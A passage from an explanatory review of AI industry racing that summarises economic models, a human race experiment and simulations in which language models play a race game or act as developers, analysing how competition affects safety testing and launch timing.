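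The recent delays were also short. Anthropic waited nine weeks and OpenAI probably less, and both kept selling other models. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that both companies face pressure to justify stock market valuations of trillions of dollars with steadily better models. Delays of a few weeks show little about whether the companies could withstand that pressure.

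### How famous cases distort the picture

People remember these launches because something went wrong or because a firm announced that it was being careful. Such a sample can easily exaggerate how often firms rush. Suppose AI firms make 200 launches and rush 40 of them. If journalists investigate a quarter of the rushed launches but only one in 40 of the others, the public will hear about 14 launches, ten of them rushed. Readers would conclude that firms rush most launches, when in fact they rushed one in five.

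The same process distorts the evidence on restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their delays themselves and received credit for them. A firm that delays a launch by two weeks because a tester found a fault has no reason to tell anyone, since the news would draw attention to the fault and the missed date. Such delays may be common, and they would be the best sign that safety testing works. Outsiders may also never learn that a firm skipped a test unless an employee tells them.

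The five cases also come from only three companies, all American and among the richest in the industry. They include no Chinese developers, small start-ups or open-weight models.

A fairer test would include every launch by several firms over a year, even those nobody wrote about. It would compare the date each firm first planned with the actual launch date, and look at how many days the firm spent on testing. The firms have those records, but no law requires them to publish the planned dates.

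## Economic models of firms racing each other

Without the firms' planned launch dates, it is hard to measure how much rivals hurry each other. Economists instead make assumptions about what firms want and can do, then calculate how such firms would behave. Several of these models explain why a firm might race even though it would prefer that every firm, including itself, went slower.

### An early model of the race

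*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, which determines how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that destroys everything of value for all the teams.

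The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The other team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. If a safe victory is worth 1, this gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. It will therefore cut its safety and overtake the leader whenever

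s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader won't choose a safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the other team's is 0.2. If both had taken every precaution, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. Racing leaves both teams worse off, but neither can improve its own result by being more careful alone.

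Close races are the most dangerous in this model. A lead of 0.5 would have let the leader take every precaution. Extra teams tend to make the race closer. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same reasoning to firms and describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety. The pressure to skip precautions is weaker if capabilities vary widely, because a firm then gives up a smaller part of its score to be safe.

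Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Later models give conflicting results on this.

### Gan's race between three firms

Gan's November 2026 model uses months and computing power instead of abstract scores. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each firm uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. The safety share stays fixed, so a firm that cuts capability research serves more customers.

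Two assumptions determine how much time a firm loses by slowing down. Its computing power doubles every six months whatever it does, and four times as much computing power only doubles the speed of research. Together they mean that a firm's capacity for research doubles every year. If T is the length of the takeoff period in months and x is the percentage of computing power spent on capability research, then

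2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At full speed, x is 50 and T is 18 months. If a firm halves its research share to 25 per cent, the square root is 1.41 and the bracket is 1.83, so the right side is 3.59. T is then 12 × log₂ 3.59, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because a slower firm has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

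The delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay also adds risk, because firms spend longer running models that are already dangerous. Gan combines the two effects in "the value of a month", which is roughly the percentage by which one more month of delay raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

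Firms race because a single winner takes half of the industry's final value, while the firms share the other half equally. Arriving first improves a firm's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. A firm that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

In a level race among three firms, arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.75 per cent of what a firm expects to earn. Better odds of winning account for 2.5 points of this, and getting the money earlier accounts for the other 0.25. The firm weighs this gain against the danger it adds. A catastrophe at one firm would destroy the future profits of all three, but the firm considers only its own loss, a third of the total. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the resulting drop in risk is worth at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, per cent of one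 firm's expected earnings to the three firms combined.

When a common rule sets one research share for every firm, all firms slow down together, so none gains on a rival, and the calculation includes every firm's losses. Another month of delay is then worthwhile whenever its value exceeds 0.25 per cent. The best common research share is 0.06 per cent, for which the arrival formula gives a takeoff period of 69 months.

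| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five firms racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three firms, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

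Gan also considers what would happen if every firm published its findings about capability immediately. No firm could get ahead, and each firm's research would speed up all of them equally, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Firms would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real firms publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish helps foreign rivals, so open research would slow them less in practice.

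### The White House Accord in Gan's model

Because the White House Accord covers safety controls and audits but not speed, its effect in Gan's model depends on how firms respond to safer conditions. If audits led every firm to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing firms would also raise the share devoted to research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if firms had the same safety share and a common rule on research.

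Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. Firms would again race faster, offsetting between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement in safety. The Accord could therefore prevent some harm without slowing anyone down. Gan does not model how well the audits work, and weak audits would achieve less than Gan estimates.

### How much of Gan's result is assumed

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose how strongly a head start affects the prize so that three racing firms would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The 69 months is calculated from these assumptions. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow firms that race at the assumed speed, but it is not evidence that real firms race at that speed.

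The results change considerably with a lower estimate of the danger. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule reduces the chance to about 4 per cent, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The best research share under the rule rises to 0.72 per cent, which gives a takeoff period of about 48 months by the arrival formula.

If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, the model can no longer reproduce the assumed race. Firms would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize for being first, because they want their profits sooner and take only a third of the danger into account. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates were not specifically for a fast takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average case. Still, a reader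 who accepts such low figures has little reason to conclude from this model that firms hurry because they are competing to be first.

Even in the main case, the share of the danger that comes from the prize is hard to determine. Gan calculates that removing the prize for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if firms already counted all the danger they added, removing the prize would close only the last 39 per cent. The prize and firms' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects, so any division between them is partly arbitrary. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, and this average drops to 44 per cent in the case with less danger.

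Firms also race less hard when the winner can expect a smaller share of the industry's value. If the winner takes a quarter instead of half, three racing firms use about 8 per cent of their computing power on research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

### What happens when more firms join

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. They find that if the industry's total resources stay constant, splitting them among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely.

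They also find that each firm can expect to benefit from reaching artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, disaster is so likely that the expected value is negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would remove the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

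More money or chips always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether they raise or lower the danger depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. When there are few competitors, firms may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make the race slower but more dangerous.

In Gan's model, too, more firms mean more danger, but for partly different reasons. A new firm brings its own computing power instead of taking some from the others. If it also adds its own danger, each firm may do less research as the number of firms grows, but total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five firms.

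### Whether one firm's restraint slows the others

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a firm can slow its rivals by committing to a slower and safer approach, provided the rivals believe it. This makes the race safer and can leave every firm better off. Gan is less optimistic. In his model of three firms, when one cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three firms.

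The rivals' response is weak because a firm's withdrawal affects them in two opposite ways. Each remaining firm's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half. The contest between them is closer, so a month's lead shifts the odds more, which encourages them to speed up. But each firm also expects to earn more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's main case, the second effect is slightly stronger. The improvement in a firm's odds from arriving a month sooner is worth about 2.25 per cent of its expected earnings, down from 2.5 per cent before the withdrawal.

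With different assumptions, the rivals would speed up. For small changes in a level race of N firms, they slow down only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize and B is what each firm keeps even if it loses. With two firms the right side is zero, so a rival always responds to restraint with restraint. With three firms it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small cut by one firm has no effect on the others. With four firms the prize would have to be more than eight times what a loser keeps.

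Firms also have different choices in the two papers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm slows down by moving resources from speed to safety, and its rivals can do the same. In Gan's model, each firm's safety share is fixed, and firms can only move computing power between research and customers. Gan also sets a more demanding test by comparing one firm's restraint with a rule that binds the whole industry. One firm's restraint could therefore help without coming close to solving the problem.

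### When firms can keep to a slower pace

Firms in the models above choose their speed once. Real firms can watch their rivals and adjust their speed, so they can reward restraint and punish racing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm passes the level that this knowledge makes safe.

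A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Whether the firms race depends on the danger of racing, λ:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer a race to a safe pace, and no equilibrium keeps them at the safe limit.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or a safe pace can last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

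In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, α is 2 and β is 1. The two boundaries are then 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if both kept to the safe limit. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Slowing down reduces its earnings by only 1.5 per cent, but that is enough to make it race. It would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same after catching up.

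Between the two boundaries, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. The firms can sustain a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either exceeds it. A voluntary agreement could be useful even without penalties, because each firm would know what to expect. Below the lower boundary, an agreement would fail because both firms would rather race. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, so they don't establish which case describes today's industry.

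The threat also works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, some time after developing it. During this delay, a firm could race in secret and build a lasting lead. If the delay were six months and safety advanced at half of top speed, the lead would equal three months of full-speed work. A longer delay makes cheating more profitable, and at moderate levels of danger, firms stop keeping to the safe pace once the delay passes a certain length. If the danger is high enough, they keep to it however long the delay.

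This creates a problem for firms that hold back powerful models for safety reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, because the longer they keep the models internal, the less their rivals know about how fast they are moving. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working within a firm, could reveal its progress before release. Armstrong and his co-authors found that such information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. Transparency is more useful when firms can react to a rival that speeds up.

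The models also differ on whether greater danger makes firms more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides when to deploy. Even an enormous risk therefore does not slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk stops permanent racing, because a leader that slows down makes disaster less likely. A firm has less reason to hold back if it thinks a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

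### When a race becomes a race to the bottom

Most of these papers are about how fast firms develop AI, but *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) is about when they release it. Two firms each choose whether to launch a new model immediately or test it for one period and launch in the next. The paper defines a race to the bottom as a case where both firms launch in the first period even though their combined profits would be highest if neither did.

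In their model, each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns a profit of 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability before it can withdraw the product. Firms that launch at the same time split the market, the profits and the liability. If one firm launches first and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market after the other firm enters.

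The simplest case is one in which testing always reveals an unsafe product. An untested launch then earns, on average,

E = (1 − λ) − λL

in the first period. The authors concentrate on cases where E is negative, so that launching early loses money. A firm might still do it because of the later advantage of being first, which is worth

P = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½)

Here δ is the weight firms give to the second period, and ρ measures how similar the two technologies' risks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

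Suppose that λ is 0.2, L is 5, δ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. An early launch then loses 0.2 on average. If being first gives a firm less than 64 per cent of the later market, both firms wait. If it gives more than 78 per cent, P exceeds 0.2 and each firm launches early whatever it expects the other to do. Each then earns 0.34 over the two periods, but would have earned 0.44 if both had waited.

Between 64 and 78 per cent, each firm launches early only if it expects the other to. If both launch early, they split the expected first-period loss, so each loses 0.1 instead of the 0.2 it would lose alone. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Two firms in this position could avoid the race just by convincing each other that they will wait.

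A race also becomes more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. If one product is safe, a similar one probably is too, so a firm can expect a serious competitor later and has more to gain by launching first. In the example, the share at which both firms launch early regardless falls from 81 per cent when their risks are unrelated to 75 per cent when they are identical. This is worrying for the AI industry, whose firms use much the same methods.

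Competition can also make firms launch too late to maximise their combined profits. If testing is unreliable and the two technologies have the same faults, a firm can learn more by watching a rival's launch than by running its own tests. Each firm may then wait for the other to launch first. In the model, a low probability of an unsafe product leads to a race to the bottom, while a higher probability leads to too few early launches. When the probability is very high, firms wait whether they compete or cooperate.

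Making firms liable for harm might not stop them from racing. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would lead a single firm to choose the best launch date for society. If consumers gain twice as much from a safe product as the firm earns, the firm should pay for a third of the harm an unsafe product causes. Two competing firms with the same liability may still launch too early, because being first is still an advantage. Choi and colleagues therefore see a case for direct regulation based on risk.

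The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent any further harm, so it does not fit open-weight models.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can push firms to be more careful if their customers suffer from unsafe products and can switch to a competitor. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models several businesses that build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies with chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice. These accidents damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

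Tsoy finds that the competing businesses spend more on safety than they would if they were maximising the whole industry's profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from its rivals. The business gains, but across the industry, customers mostly move from one business to another.

The effect can be substantial. A business's profit depends more on its own accident costs than the industry's profit does, by a factor of

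(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of businesses and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five businesses and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If doubling the amount of safety data halves the costs of accidents that training can prevent, each business aims for about 1.9 times as much safety data as the industry would choose.

Adding competitors does not always increase safety. Stronger competition cuts profits, which gives each business less reason to invest in safety, so total safety spending can fall. If the model provider has enough customers, it may make the investment instead, because one improvement to its model helps all of them. It may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not fully reflect how much its customers gain.

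In Tsoy's model, the competitive pressure to be safe acts on businesses that buy from providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main model has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between providers would have the same effect. The model also covers only routine failures, such as toxic language and bad advice, because Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes, the main subject of the racing models.

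*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) helps explain why the results differ. Trout argues that markets encourage care over small risks and accidents involving a company's own products, because customers can punish the company. Markets work much less well for catastrophes that harm outsiders. A firm also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less when the possible harm is enormous. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he argues for compulsory insurance, but the distinction does not depend on that proposal.

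Competition could make a coding assistant more reliable without making it harder for criminals to misuse. A programmer notices when the assistant deletes the wrong file, but has little reason to pay for protection against someone else using the model to attack a hospital, and may even find the safeguards annoying.

### One final prize or many launches

In the economic models by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by Gan, and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms compete for one very large prize at the end of the race. In today's market, leads usually last only weeks, and a firm that loses the lead can regain it with its next release. If being first brings only a few weeks of extra sales, a firm risks much less by testing for another month than it would in a race with one winner.

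But a firm decides again with every model whether to shorten the tests. Even a small temptation to do so could have a large effect over ten launches a year, particularly if nothing goes wrong the first few times. A firm might also see each launch as a step towards the final prize, because customers provide the money and data for the next model. A short-lived lead would then be worth more than the sales it brings in.

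No model here combines these features. Zhang and colleagues' model of release timing has repeated launches, but testing is a fixed cost that takes no time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn money continuously and respond to each other, but they do not choose how thoroughly to test a product. Choi and colleagues' model includes testing and a release date, but each firm launches only one product. The first-mover advantage in their model is the hardest number to estimate for real firms. OpenRouter's sales records suggest that it is smaller for programming than for uses such as role-play.

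None of these economic models includes visibility either. Firms in them gain by being ahead or launching first, but never by getting people to talk about them. In practice, a firm can get publicity without a full release, as Anthropic did with its restricted preview of Mythos, and this gives it less reason to hurry one. But if attention lasts only until a rival's next announcement, a firm has a reason to keep launching even when its AI models have barely improved.

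## Experiments and simulations of a race

The economic models assume that firms choose whatever pays best, given what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way by recruiting participants online to compete in a small race for real money.

### The rules of the game

Two anonymous participants each play a company in a technology race. In every round, both choose at the same time between Safe development, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the competitor does. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one.

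The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units (£2), and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. A player who loses the race faces no setback and keeps their earnings from the rounds.

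Here is a possible five-round race:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins and has 108.4 units, including the prize. Because A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, its risk of losing everything in the 60 per cent treatment is 36 per cent (0.6 × 3/5). A's expected payoff is therefore 69.4 units (0.64 × 108.4). B keeps 6.6 units for certain.

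A's choice in round 4 decided the race. If A had played Safe, the players would have tied, each with 57 units and a 24 per cent risk of losing them, for an expected payoff of 43.3 units. Playing Unsafe raised A's expected payoff by 26 units and lowered B's by almost 37. In the 90 per cent treatment, it would also have raised A's expected payoff, from 36.5 units for a tie to 49.9 for a win.

Over a race of average length (nine rounds), two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 27.2 each in the 60 per cent treatment and 6.8 in the 90 per cent treatment, so in those treatments both players would be better off if neither took risks. In the 10 per cent treatment they can expect 61.2 each, slightly more than with Safe play, so that treatment is not a race to the bottom.

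### What the planned comparisons found

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, to predict their choices in the race.

The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both treatments, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

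The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment after early participants did not behave as their theory predicted. People in this treatment chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. That is significantly more than in the other two treatments in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. The treatments also ran in different months and had different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the analysed participants in the 10 per cent treatment, 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent treatment. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a lower risk made people less careful.

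People responded to the risk much less sharply than the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled a population of players who tend to copy the strategies that earn most. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that this model, at its main setting, predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10, 60 and 90 per cent respectively. The model fits the real choices better when its players follow payoffs only loosely and often switch strategy at random.

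### How players reacted to their competitor

After finding no support for their hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They had not committed to these exploratory analyses in advance. Such results are more likely to be flukes, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will usually find a pattern by chance.

The clearest pattern was that people chose Unsafe more often after their competitor had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, a competitor's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.607) for a player who was about level in the race and whose own last move was Safe. If such a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, they would now do so about 65 per cent of the time.

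The effect of race position is much less certain. In the table, a negative number in the last column means that players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often.

| Analysis | Competitor just chose Unsafe | Each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Separate effects, plus the player's first move | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | +0.065 (not significant) |
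| Effects that depend on each other | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Effects that depend on each other, plus the player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Preregistered model, with a separate baseline for each pair | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, only one of the five analyses supports the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe development. That estimate applies only when both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe competitor, the same analysis gives +0.17 (−0.296 + 0.466), so being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

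The sign of the estimate may change because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so people who prefer Unsafe are often in the lead. This can hide any tendency to choose Unsafe less once ahead. Accounting for a player's first move, a rough measure of this preference, shifts the estimate in the direction expected under this explanation.

The competitor's influence is also weaker in the preregistered model. Some pairs play Unsafe a lot throughout, so the two players' moves will match even if neither is reacting to the other. The model gives every pair its own baseline, which removes much of that similarity but may also remove some real reactions.

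Pham and colleagues reran the most detailed analysis on the published data and got nearly identical coefficients (0.606 and −0.295). This confirms the calculation but does not show that the pattern would appear again with new participants.

### Why this experiment cannot isolate competition

Every participant had a competitor, so nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some of it may have been unrelated to the race, since Unsafe paid 1.4 units more every round. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied only the maximum risk and kept the competition the same.

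The researchers also did not control what the competitors did. Each player's move depends on the whole history of the race, so a player who chooses Unsafe after a rival does may be reacting to something earlier. Having people play against a computer that chose its moves at random would better test whether they copy a rival's risks.

The game also leaves out the danger that worries critics of the AI industry, which is that an unsafe model can harm people who had no say in its release. A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt strangers, or less careful if someone else suffered the harm.

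Because losers face no setback, a player can also earn more by losing on purpose. Against someone who always plays Unsafe in the 90 per cent treatment, a player who starts with Safe and then always plays Unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps about 16.6 units. Playing Unsafe from the start would produce a tie and an expected payoff of only 6.8. An AI firm is unlikely to think it could gain by losing a race.

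### Experiments that vary competition

Economists have studied races and contests in the laboratory for decades. In their review of this work, Fernández Domingos and Han find that people often take more risks when risk-taking improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes most of the reward. These effects depend on the rules and the players. They also cite Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment as a rare earlier study of a repeated race under uncertainty. But few of these experiments include a risky choice that both speeds up a player's progress and adds to the danger over time.

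An experiment about scientific research tests more directly whether having rivals makes people check less. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) gave 260 students grids of 25 covered tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. Students could uncover one tile per second and guess the more common colour whenever they liked. Uncovering more tiles made a guess safer but took time. Tiokhin and Derex calculate that someone who has seen six yellow tiles and one blue can be about 88 per cent sure that yellow is the majority.

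Students without a rival had 20 minutes to solve as many grids as they could, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. The others raced against the recorded guesses of an earlier student on the same grids. If the earlier student had already guessed a grid correctly, the later one could gain nothing from it, just as a scientist gets little credit for publishing a discovery second.

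Students with a rival uncovered about 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their chance of guessing correctly was about 7 percentage points lower. Tiokhin and Derex had predicted both effects, and the journal had accepted their plan before they ran the main experiment. The time limit also gave students without a rival a reason to hurry, so the comparison probably understates how much a rival can reduce checking.

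Half the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, which tested whether competition would make them work faster instead of checking less. Those with a rival again uncovered fewer tiles (about 3.1) and were about 7 points less accurate, but there was no evidence that they solved the problems faster. An AI firm facing a rival can also cut its tests or speed them up, but the result may not apply to firms, because the students may have found it easier to guess early than to do arithmetic faster.

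The experiment provides better evidence about competition than the AI race does, because only some of the students had a rival. But Tiokhin and Derex warn that their game leaves out much of real competition. The recorded rivals could not react, and every grid was a separate problem, so a mistake on one did not make the next harder. An AI firm that launches a faulty model may have to repair it while building its successor, which gives it a reason for caution that the students lacked.

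### AI models as players

Pham and colleagues had language models play the AI race game with two to five companies. In the two-player game, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17 per cent of the first five rounds, Claude Opus 5 in 33 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 83 per cent. People chose it in 56 per cent, but individuals varied far more than repeated runs of most of the models.

If more rivals meant more pressure, Unsafe play should have risen with the number of companies. It did not rise steadily for either AI model tested in larger groups:

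| AI model | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

The paper does not present this as a test of group size alone, because adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. There was also no matching two-player condition.

It is also unclear how well such players understand the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In other models, describing a company's executive as a risk-taker rather than very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore better evidence of how AI models respond to instructions than of how rival firms behave.

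### A simulated market for test scores

The Stanford-led simulation by Dave and colleagues covers a whole market instead of a single race. It follows six AI developers, a testing organisation, customers, funders, a regulator and a news outlet for 40 months. Language models control the developers, funders and regulator in some runs, and simple rules control them in others. Customers and the news outlet always follow rules.

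Each month, a developer divides its budget between research, safety and its product. Customers choose developers partly by leaderboard scores and partly by experience, and bad news makes more of a developer's customers look for alternatives. Funders respond to market share, news coverage and safety incidents. The regulator can publish advice, order an audit or impose a sanction.

Every AI model in the simulation has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and carrying out tasks. A test score is a weighted sum of these abilities, plus some noise. Customer satisfaction is also mostly a weighted sum, but its weights reflect customers' needs and differ from those in the tests. Reasoning has an average weight of about 0.26 in the tests and 0.18 in customers' needs at the start, while communication has 0.17 in the tests and 0.27 in customers' needs.

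A 0.1 improvement in reasoning would raise a developer's average score by 0.026 and customer satisfaction by 0.018, while the same improvement in communication would raise the score by 0.017 and satisfaction by 0.027. A developer that wants to climb the leaderboard will therefore work on reasoning, even though its customers would gain more from better communication. The simulated developers lean heavily towards the leaderboard because the simulation assigns test results 80 per cent of the weight in directing research and customers' needs 20 per cent.

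Dave and colleagues used the simulation to check whether keeping test questions secret would bring scores closer to satisfaction. In the runs with language models, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 tests but widened it on the other three. For example, the secret part of a medical test gave more credit for reasoning and less for knowledge than the public part. Developers were already strong in reasoning, so their scores rose even though their models were no more useful to doctors than before.

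A further experiment let developers pay for extra leaderboard attempts and early access to new tests. In two pairs of runs with language models, this slightly widened the average gap between scores and satisfaction and reduced the share of budgets spent on safety by about one percentage point. It also made the market less concentrated, whereas in 30 runs with rule-based developers it tended to make the market more concentrated. Two pairs of runs are too few to settle which result is right.

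The authors call the simulation a source of hypotheses because its results depend on numbers they chose. They set the weights of the tests by hand and estimated customers' needs from surveys and other evidence about each profession. Nobody can directly observe the true abilities of real AI models or how satisfied all their users are, so the simulation can't be decisively checked against the market. In one run, a critical safety incident cost the leading developer 36 percentage points of market share in a month. Whether real customers punish failures so severely would be useful to study, but it can't be established from the simulation.

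It also can't show whether competition speeds up releases, because the number of developers is always six and none of them decides when to launch a model or holds one back after a bad internal test.
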